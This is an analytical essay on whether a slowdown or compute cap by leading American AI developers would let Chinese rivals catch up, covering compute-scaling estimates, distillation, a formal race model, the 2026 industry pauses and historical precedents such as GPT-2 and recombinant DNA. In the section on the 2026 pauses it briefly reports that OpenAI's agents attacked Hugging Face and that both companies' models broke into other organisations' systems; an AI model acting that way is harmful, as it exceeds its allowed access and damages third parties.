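Solving 3.5^α = 1.9 gives α = ln(1.9)/ln(3.5) ≈ 0.51, so research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A laboratory needs four times the compute to work twice as fast, and if it gives up three quarters of its compute, it still works half as fast as before.

Other estimates of the exponent differ. A comment under *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 3.5 times slower once AI does all the research. Before then, it would apparently be about half as fast. These figures imply exponents of 0.78 and 0.43. The exponent rises with automation because a cut in compute then reduces the number of AI researchers as well as experiments.

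| Exponent | Speed advantage from 3.5 times the compute | Speed left after halving compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1.7 times | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 71% |
| 0.78 | 2.7 times | 58% |

These exponents come from judgment and assumptions about how research works, not from measurement, so a result that holds for only one of them is weak.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate of how far a compute cut would set a developer back, because its model ties the pace of progress to the *growth* of compute. On that view, a developer that halves its compute once and then resumes normal growth suffers a fixed delay. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the delay is 12 × ln(2)/ln(15), or about three months, and a cut of three quarters causes a delay of about six months. ChinaTalk similarly argues that American companies could give up a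 large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect. Under the square-root rule, halving compute leads to a similar loss in the first year, about 3.5 months, but the loss recurs every year, so the choice between the two methods matters a great deal for a cap that lasts several years.

### One company slows down

When one American company slows down, its rivals keep nearly everything they had. Chinese developers can distil its competitors' models instead. The competitors, who usually catch up within seven to fifteen weeks, keep their own staff and chips. They may also gain some chips. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon expects to be short of computing power this year and next, so other customers would probably take whatever the slowing company stopped renting.

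If Anthropic and OpenAI were level and one of them halved its research compute, it would fall about 3.5 months behind the other in a year under the square-root rule. The next group of developers, which trailed by 5.9 months in September 2026, would catch it after about 20 months if they kept up their own pace. The slowed company would therefore stay in the leading group for a long time, but the other leading company would continue at full speed, so the world would reach each new capability at about the same time.

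A slowdown by the leader could weaken or strengthen other companies' motives to race. thezvi argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, which implies that they would feel less pressure if it slowed down. But a competitor would have a reason to speed up if it saw a chance to take first place and the customers that go with it.

Amodei gives some evidence that rivals copy responsible practices. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice and told the companies they had turned down, those companies almost always became much more interested in it. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But these practices require much less of a company than giving up months of progress, and Amodei doesn't rely on imitation to control the pace. In his September plan, Anthropic admits evaluators on its own, but limiting the rate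 of progress requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, some of it with government help because of legal obstacles.

For a single company, then, the assumption that others will carry on is close to the truth.

### All American companies cap their research

ChinaTalk treats a restriction on inputs or methods as the most representative proposal for pacing. A law might limit the compute that companies use for research, or limit their use of AI to automate that research. ChinaTalk concludes that such a restriction would erase "a chunk of the US lead" but would probably leave the US ahead.

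Parrack argues that an American laboratory could match a Chinese laboratory's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or increase its lead by using twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, and in either case have the rest available for safety and security.

This is correct if each side depends only on its own research. But on Epoch AI's scores the lag has stayed at around six or seven months, so Chinese developers have been improving about as fast as American ones. If their own research runs at only 53% of the American speed (1/1.9), the other 47% must come from another source, and drafting is the obvious candidate. Losing that 47% would set them back by about 5.6 months in a year, within the three to seven months estimated for drafting.

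An American cap would leave the rival with fewer new models and methods to copy, and the effect on the leader's lead depends on how much that slows the rival. The table below applies the square-root rule to a leader with 3.5 times the rival's compute and shows the change in the lead, in months, over one year of the cap.

| Research compute the leader keeps | Leader's speed | Rival keeps its present pace | Rival's borrowing falls in step with the leader's speed | Rival can no longer borrow |
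|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87% | −1.6 | −0.9 | +4.0 |
| 57% (twice the rival's) | 76% | −2.9 | −1.6 | +2.7 |
| 50% | 71% | −3.5 | −1.9 | +2.1 |
| 29% (equal to the rival's) | 53% | −5.6 | −3.0 | 0 |

A leader could give up 71% of its research compute before the rival started catching up, but only if the rival could no longer borrow anything. If the rival still borrows, any cut shrinks the leader's lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion fits the case where borrowing falls in proportion to the leader's speed.

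An assessor can also start from how much of its lead the leader is willing to lose. Suppose the true lead is eight months and the leader is willing to lose half of it over a year. If the rival keeps its present pace, the leader can give up 56% of its research compute. If the rival's borrowing from the leader falls in proportion to the leader's pace, the leader can give up 86%. With the exponent for fully automated research, 0.78, the first figure drops to about 41%, so a compute cap that looked acceptable in 2026 might need loosening as research is automated.

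### What happened when Chinese developers lost some American inputs

Reports from November and December 2026 suggest that Chinese developers would not keep up their current pace. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which was planned for November. Moonshot, which prefers to rent its chips abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 might then appear around mid-2027.

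If each release brings the same improvement, Moonshot's pace would at least halve. Under the square-root rule, a developer's pace halves when it loses three quarters of its compute, and a company that trains mostly abroad could plausibly lose that much. However, the sources were anonymous, and Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

A research cap would resemble only part of what happened that autumn, because it would reduce what Chinese developers can copy but not their access to rented chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that defences against distillation mainly slow the updates between major releases, while limits on rented chips slow the large initial training runs behind new flagship models. Zhipu's delay is therefore better evidence of what a cap would do than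 Moonshot's forecast is.

The chip rules affect how much the United States could cut its AI compute under a cap without losing ground to China. According to IFP, cited in the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If the United States closed both routes, China would lose about 45% of its compute, and American companies could give up the same share of theirs without changing the ratio between the two countries. Closing both routes completely is unlikely, and Chinese companies would lose different amounts. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, whereas Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu are smaller and unprofitable.

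Chinese developers are already looking for substitutes. Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets the model perform like one three or four times as large. Moonshot is trying to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. These substitutes could replace more of the lost help the longer an American slowdown lasts.

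### What the leader does with the compute it saves

Under a research cap, American companies could use the spare chips to serve customers or strengthen their defences. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models became equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker.

He also calculates how much compute each country would have left to run models if China used half of its compute for research. If the United States had 9 units and China had 1, China would have 0.5 left. If the United States also used 0.5 for research, it would have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. That assumes only one American laboratory does research at that level. If three laboratories each used 0.5, the ratio would be 15. The advantage is still very large, but running more copies helps less against a danger that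 a single copy can cause, such as a biological weapon design.

Parrack also describes two benefits that would partly offset the disadvantages of slowing down. A steadier pace might avoid some of the failed training runs and forced pauses that delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. It would also give companies time to protect their models against theft.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP favor a cap that starts only when needed. They propose setting thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research and encouraging companies to move resources away from the riskiest research once they cross one. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. A threshold would at least keep the leader from giving up its lead before it had a specific danger to address.

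Much of the safety regulation under debate would slow the leader far less than a cap would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the 2025 testing and disclosure laws at about 1% of training costs, with perhaps another 1% for later demands such as independent audits. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that is a loss of less than three days. Officials who cite China to oppose such laws therefore need a very different argument from those who oppose a moratorium.

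### Companies keep researching but delay releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies build models as fast as before but test them for longer before selling them. This is not pacing, because capabilities inside the companies keep growing at the same speed, but anyone who wants to distil the new models has to wait longer for access.

ChinaTalk gives an example in which drafting, or learning from American models, is worth about six months to Chinese developers. If American companies delay releasing their models by an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the true gap between the best models on each side and might widen it.

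If American developers waited longer to release their models, their lead would look much smaller in public scores, and anyone judging the policy by those scores would probably conclude that it had failed. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and release models two months after finishing them, while Chinese developers release theirs at once. The gap between released models is then six months. Waiting another six months would reduce that gap to zero, putting China level with the United States on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even if the true lead stayed at eight months. If losing access to new American models also set Chinese developers back by four months, the true lead would grow to 12 months, but the public gap would be only four.

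Delays would also affect companies' finances. Chinese start-ups depend on new releases to raise funds, and a model that looked equal to the best American one would help them do so. ChinaTalk acknowledges that American companies would lose revenue but argues that it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so even a small share of that lost revenue would matter to them.

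Withholding an American model protects against misuse only until a Chinese developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, which criminals can use instead. If the true gap is eight months, waiting much longer than that adds little protection unless the delay itself slows the Chinese developer.

### The argument that a slowdown would let China catch up

American officials tend to say that a slowdown would put the US lead at risk. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a Chinese state-media article. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead. David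 Sacks, who put the lead at six to nine months, said that "every month counts".

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and another in which China is close behind. The second results from weak chip controls and continued distillation, not from a deliberate American slowdown. But the paper also gives three reasons why losing a lead could be worse than one would expect from the number of months lost.

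An advantage in compute compounds once AI does much of the research. The country that first has a model like Claude Mythos Preview can also use it to break into its rival's systems before the rival has an equivalent. When the two countries are nearly even, companies feel more pressure to skip safety measures and governments become more reluctant to require them. A slowdown meant to make room for safety could therefore reduce that room if it lets the rival catch up.

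AI-driven research also weakens the argument that Chinese developers depend on American ones. Once a Chinese developer has models good enough to do research, it can generate and test its own ideas and needs fewer from abroad. Suppose the leader reaches the point at which AI would double its research speed but chooses not to use it that way. A rival eight months behind reaches the same point eight months later, doubles its own speed and catches up after another eight months. The leader would lose its lead in 16 months without slowing below its old pace.

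In that calculation, the rival benefits from automation as much as the leader would have. With 3.5 times less compute and the exponent for automated research, the rival would be about 2.7 times slower than a leader that also automated. It would therefore move at only about three quarters of the capped leader's pace and would not catch up through its own research. But if Beijing pooled its chips and cut the ratio to 1.5, the rival would gain nearly half a month on the capped leader every month. A cap on compute would still let the leader automate research within the limit, whereas a ban on automated research would give up that benefit while the rival remained free to pursue it.

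A rival might also overtake the leader after catching up. Epoch AI notes that a developer that has caught up is better placed to move past the frontier later. An original method could then put the rival ahead, and the leader might not know until the rival released its next model.

People who expect rivals to build dangerous AI anyway often point to China's talent, electricity and data. Qian finds that none of these would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China can't turn its extra electricity into compute without advanced chips. Chinese and American developers also train their models on largely the same internet data, and only about 1.1% of internet content is in Chinese.

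Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and nobody had a clear answer. The same question is a useful test for anyone who says the lead is too small to allow pacing. Unless they can give a number of months and a reason for it, their objection would apply to a lead of any size.

The opposing case is strongest against a long slowdown that bans automated research while Chinese developers keep their access to chips and American models. It is much weaker against a one-year limit on compute, because even a Chinese rival that kept its full pace would close only part of an eight-month lead.

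### Whether China wants the same thing

If the leader slows down, a rival that is simply following it has less reason to press on, but one that wants the most powerful system possible has a reason to use the opportunity. In his written testimony to Congress, Chan describes Chinese policymakers as closer to followers. He says that their goal is to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research, education and government, rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can do.

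Astral Codex Ten calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". In this view, China accepts that its models will lag by a year or two while it builds up its chip industry, and expects to win by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government that believed superintelligence was close would not accept that lag.

China's chip policy supports this reading. The government in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, accepting slower AI development now in return for less dependence on foreign chips later. Chinese regulators also held up model releases for three to six months in 2023, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*.

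Government policy is poor evidence of what Chinese companies want. Astral Codex Ten says that the Chinese don't believe in superintelligence, but makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long". A guest on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* says China is running several races at once, including one to keep pace with American models.

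Wide use of AI may also require frontier models. Chan himself says that China's military and security agencies, which would value any advantage over their American counterparts, have long sought AI for defensive and offensive purposes. Anthropic describes the Chinese leadership as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, citing tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating such beliefs as dogma and ignoring contrary evidence. The state investment is compatible with aiming either to lead in AI or to use it widely, since wide use also requires chips.

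Beijing is probably not racing to AGI now, but wants to stay close enough to catch up with whoever is. That should make it less likely to speed up and overtake a leader that slows down. It could change its mind quickly if its leaders saw what such systems can do from a Chinese model. The American research group IAPS expects a Chinese equivalent of Mythos in February 2027. Such a model might make Beijing more ambitious, or it might frighten the government into tighter controls, as Mythos did in Washington.

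### What a formal race model predicts

In the argument so far, Chinese developers slow down because they have fewer resources, regardless of what they want. A rival might also choose to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice.

In one model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

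Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival prefers not to overtake as long as:

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The safety level rises to 0.4 if *e* is 0.5 and to 0.8 if *e* is 0.25, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

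The paper's main results are that more teams and more enmity between them can each make disaster more likely. Suppose capabilities are random between 0 and 1, enmity is complete and no team knows any capability, even its own. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and with three the level falls to about 0.33. Information can also increase the danger, which surprised the authors. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the winner's average safety falls from 0.5 to 0.33, because teams that know they are close choose lower safety levels. Publishing the gap between teams can therefore do harm when the gap is small, though it helps when the gap is large.

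The model leaves out drafting, but adding it is simple. If the rival's capability falls by *d* for every unit of safety the leader adopts, because a slower leader gives it less to copy, the limit on the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*e* − *d*), provided that *e* is larger than *d*. The rival's dependence on the leader therefore has the same effect as lower enmity. With complete enmity (*e* = 1) and *d* at 0.47, the share of Chinese progress attributed above to borrowing, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.38 instead of 0.2.

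The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure enmity on this scale. The model also assumes that a single winner takes everything and that the winner's lack of safety is the only danger. If the contest had no fixed end, a rival that fell behind could still compete later and would have less reason to take risks.

### When a rival would choose to slow down too

The model implies that the rival will slow down too only if it cares about the danger and does not see the leader's success as an equal disaster. If the rival thinks its own system would be safe, it will treat a slower leader as an opportunity. If it fears that either side's system could escape control, and was hurrying mainly because the leader was, it gains from slowing down too.

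The rival also has to believe that the leader has slowed down. A delayed release is hard to tell apart from secret progress, and a leader that only delays releases would in fact still be making progress in secret. A compute cap is easier to check, especially with outside evaluators inside the companies and chips that report their location. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications expert quoted by Sputnik, predicts that no company will really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". As long as Chinese officials share that view, announcing a slowdown won't by itself change their plans.

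It also helps if the leader can speed up again. A leader that keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers can return them to research if a rival sprints. A rival that knows this has less to gain from sprinting than one that has seen the leader dismantle its research programme.

American proposals tend to meet the last condition and weaken the first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stricter chip controls and action against distillation alongside pacing. These measures increase the lead and slow Chinese developers directly, but they also give Chinese commentators grounds to describe the plan as containment, which Ma and others promptly did. An assessor can therefore count on some forced slowing of Chinese developers when American companies cap their research together, but should leave a voluntary Chinese slowdown out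 of the central estimate and treat it as a possibility to test through negotiation.

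## Checking the estimate against past cases of restraint

Estimates of how rivals would respond to a slowdown are mostly calculations, but an assessor can check them against past cases in which leaders held back. For each case, the assessor can ask who held back and for how long, what the rivals did, and whether the restraint caused their response. The last question is the hardest to answer because rivals usually have their own reasons to slow down or carry on.

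### The pauses of 2026

The leading American developers held back at least seven times in 2026.

| When | Who held back, and from what | How long | What competitors did around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic, from the general release of Claude Mythos | About four months | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April |
| Between late July and 18 August | OpenAI, from trial-and-error training of models it meant to release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Anthropic paused some training too; xAI released Grok 4.6 |
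| August | Anthropic, from outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training too |
| By mid-September | Meta, from launching a Muse model | Not stated | OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, from training its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | OpenAI, from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out in its place, by 26 November | Google released several Gemini 4 models; Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 |
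| November to January | Anthropic, from pre-training its next model | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the longest of these cases and the least discussed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Amodei said the decision had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Meanwhile, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 Pro, which was nearly equal to Mythos. OpenAI must have been developing that model long before April, so Anthropic's restraint neither caused the release nor prevented it. The public got this level of capability from a different company, much as we would expect from the release data when one company holds back alone.

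OpenAI's first pause, which followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, was narrower than the headlines implied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. Although the pause was limited, OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

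The second pause covered more but ended sooner. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival that wanted to resume when OpenAI did would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

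Less is known about the cases at Meta and Anthropic in late summer. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay in mid-September, when he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Anthropic described its measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and thezvi noted in *AI #196* that the company had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November. Customers therefore skipped a version and waited less than two months for the next.

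Anthropic's November delay is the closest thing to a fair test, because the company says no incident prompted it. Its competitors released or announced new models in those weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the news aggregator Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meta announced Ember, a model for managing AI agents, which Rike and Buchanan (2026) covered in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* on 13 November. Amazon presented an open-weight model called Ergo, as Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reported in December. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers still had more new models by the end of the year.

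### Copying a safeguard and copying a delay

The year's clearest case of imitation began on 12 September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with almost the same access as employees, who check whether a company follows its own safety rules. A few hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that this was a great idea and "we will do the same". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces his post. The timing and wording leave little doubt that Amodei's promise led to Altman's.

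But embedded evaluators do not slow the improvement of a company's models. Altman also agreed that developers should pace the frontier, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Even the copied safeguard is weaker in practice. According to thezvi, the companies are letting evaluators in without the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

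OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had published how its models' perplexity had changed over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. According to thezvi, OpenAI wants to use it for pacing. If every company published the number, outsiders could see more easily whether a company had slowed down, but publishing it would not itself slow any company.

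An assessor should therefore note separately whether a rival copied a safeguard, whether it spoke in favour of slower development, and whether it slowed down. Only slowing down counts against the claim's second premise. In 2026 OpenAI responded to Anthropic by copying a safeguard and speaking in favour of slower development, but there is no good evidence that any developer slowed down because another had.

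OpenAI and Anthropic were both pausing some of their training in August, but this is only an apparent exception, because neither was copying the other. Each had just discovered that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, which was reason enough to pause whatever the other company did. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but he also noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

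### Why a pause of a few weeks proves so little

A company finishes training a model well before selling it, so the models rivals release during a pause can't show whether they responded to it. Google, for example, decided to train Gemini 4 Neon long before Anthropic's essay. If training takes three months, the first releases that could reflect a response to that essay would appear around March 2027.

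A lack of record-setting releases from rivals during a short pause is no more informative. A new model takes the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every 50 days. If such models arrived at random at that rate, the chance that none would appear in *t* days would be e^(−*t*/50), which is 76% for two weeks and 43% for six weeks. That rate includes models from every company, including the one that paused, so the chance that rivals would release no record-setting model is higher.

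A short pause would not show up in the scores either. At 14 points a year, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would lose about 1.6 points, and one that stopped for 11 days would lose 0.4, both less than the usual margin of error.

The lack of a comparison group is a more basic problem. To learn whether Anthropic's delay slowed its competitors, one would need similar companies that didn't know about it. But every developer saw the same announcements, went through the same summer of incidents, and faced questions from the same politicians. Chinese developers were further removed from these events and might have served as a rough comparison, but in the same months they lost rented chips and some of their access to American models. Zhipu's late flagship model shows how new restrictions affect a company, so it can't be used to judge whether Zhipu chose to match anyone else's delay.

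Outsiders can't be sure how large the restraint was, either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The strongest evidence of a delay is the company's stock market filing of 26 October, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month", because a false statement there would carry legal risk. A commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time, which makes the effective delay shorter than six weeks.

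It is also uncertain how much the delay would hurt Anthropic, and rivals will more readily match a delay that does little harm. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". Világgazdaság argues that investors might welcome it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying customers, so training less could improve its finances. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. If slowing down improves a company's finances, competition is a weaker obstacle than the companies say. But a developer that slows down to save money will speed up again when it can afford to.

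A useful test would need a longer pause and a record, made before the pause, of when each company planned to start its next training run. Evaluators embedded at several companies could keep these records. An assessor could then see whether rivals changed their dates after the leader changed its own, without waiting for the models to be released.

### Objections from smaller developers, and a lawsuit

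In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Their statement is evidence from people who know the companies well, but it also gives their employers an excuse for continuing.

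Companies behind the leaders do not want to join in. David Bellamy works at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, which he estimates is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he says that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model when it begins "is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst of the Canadian developer Cohere makes a similar complaint about a slowdown that the large companies arrange privately. Perplexity, another AI company, advises scepticism whenever a business asks for regulation that protects its position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, fears that smaller firms would have to sell themselves to the incumbents or close.

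These companies' obvious interest makes their statements more useful for predicting what they would do. They would probably not slow down voluntarily to match the leaders. How much this matters depends on who else holds back. If the leading companies stopped improving and a developer six months behind kept up its pace, it would catch up in six months. If the leaders slowed to half speed, it would take about a year, assuming it didn't need new American models to learn from.

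According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's proposed law would bar only frontier companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A smaller developer could therefore keep catching up until it reached a threshold, which addresses Bellamy's complaint for as long as his institute stays behind. The thresholds would have to apply to newcomers as soon as they reached them, or the leaders' restraint would only let another developer cross them first.

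Competition law is a separate obstacle. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the owner of Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced the value of the subscriptions. They cite the July petition and the public replies to Amodei on 12 September as evidence of an agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

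The plaintiffs object to the agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, as ETV Bharat notes. American law broadly draws the same line, since competitors may not agree to restrain trade but a company may see what a rival does and decide by itself to do the same.

So the suit leaves parallel restraint lawful but makes it risky to arrange. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin. President Trump, whose administration would have to grant a waiver, called the danger of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Whatever the court decides, the case gives companies a reason not to say that they slowed down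 because a competitor had. The absence of such statements therefore does not prove that no company did so.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing prose, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. The restraint lasted nearly nine months and applied only to the release, since OpenAI had already built the model.

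Others took about six months to replicate GPT-2. On 22 August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a model of the same size and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. That month the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

OpenAI's example and arguments probably did cause some others to hold back. OpenAI said that August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size version before Gokaslan and Cohen did. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his replica but changed his mind after long discussions with other people in the field. This restraint made little difference, because a single team that disagreed was enough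 to make a full-size model public.

The case supports the first two premises of the claim about rivals, because rivals were close and the leader's restraint did not stop them. We can learn very little from it about the danger, because OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is also a poor guide to who could do the same today. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper, and two graduates could find the computing power, but a frontier model in 2026 needs far more chips than any such team could get. Far fewer developers could therefore build a model that the leader held back, but those developers still catch up with one another within months.

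### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that they might accidentally give a common gut bacterium the genes for a toxin or a tumour. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses.

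The scientists had no power to enforce the moratorium, but laboratories in other countries followed it, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its researchers to stop such work. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 scientists from the United States and abroad met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the moratorium.

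In this case, the restraint very probably caused the rivals to stop. The experiments were feasible and scientifically attractive, no accident had occurred, and researchers stopped soon after the request in the letter. None of the 2026 pauses has such a clear sequence of events.

One reason the restraint worked is that biologists would have gained almost nothing by cheating. They earned credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. Nobody was making money from the technique yet either. The rules mostly held, but the first serious breach came in 1977, once there was a prospect of profit. Several groups were competing to clone the gene for insulin, and the first biotechnology companies had appeared. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the US government had certified it as safe. They destroyed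 the material afterwards.

It also helped that the moratorium was temporary. Berg's letter asked for a delay until scientists had assessed the risks, and within months they had a way to resume the work.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Around the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

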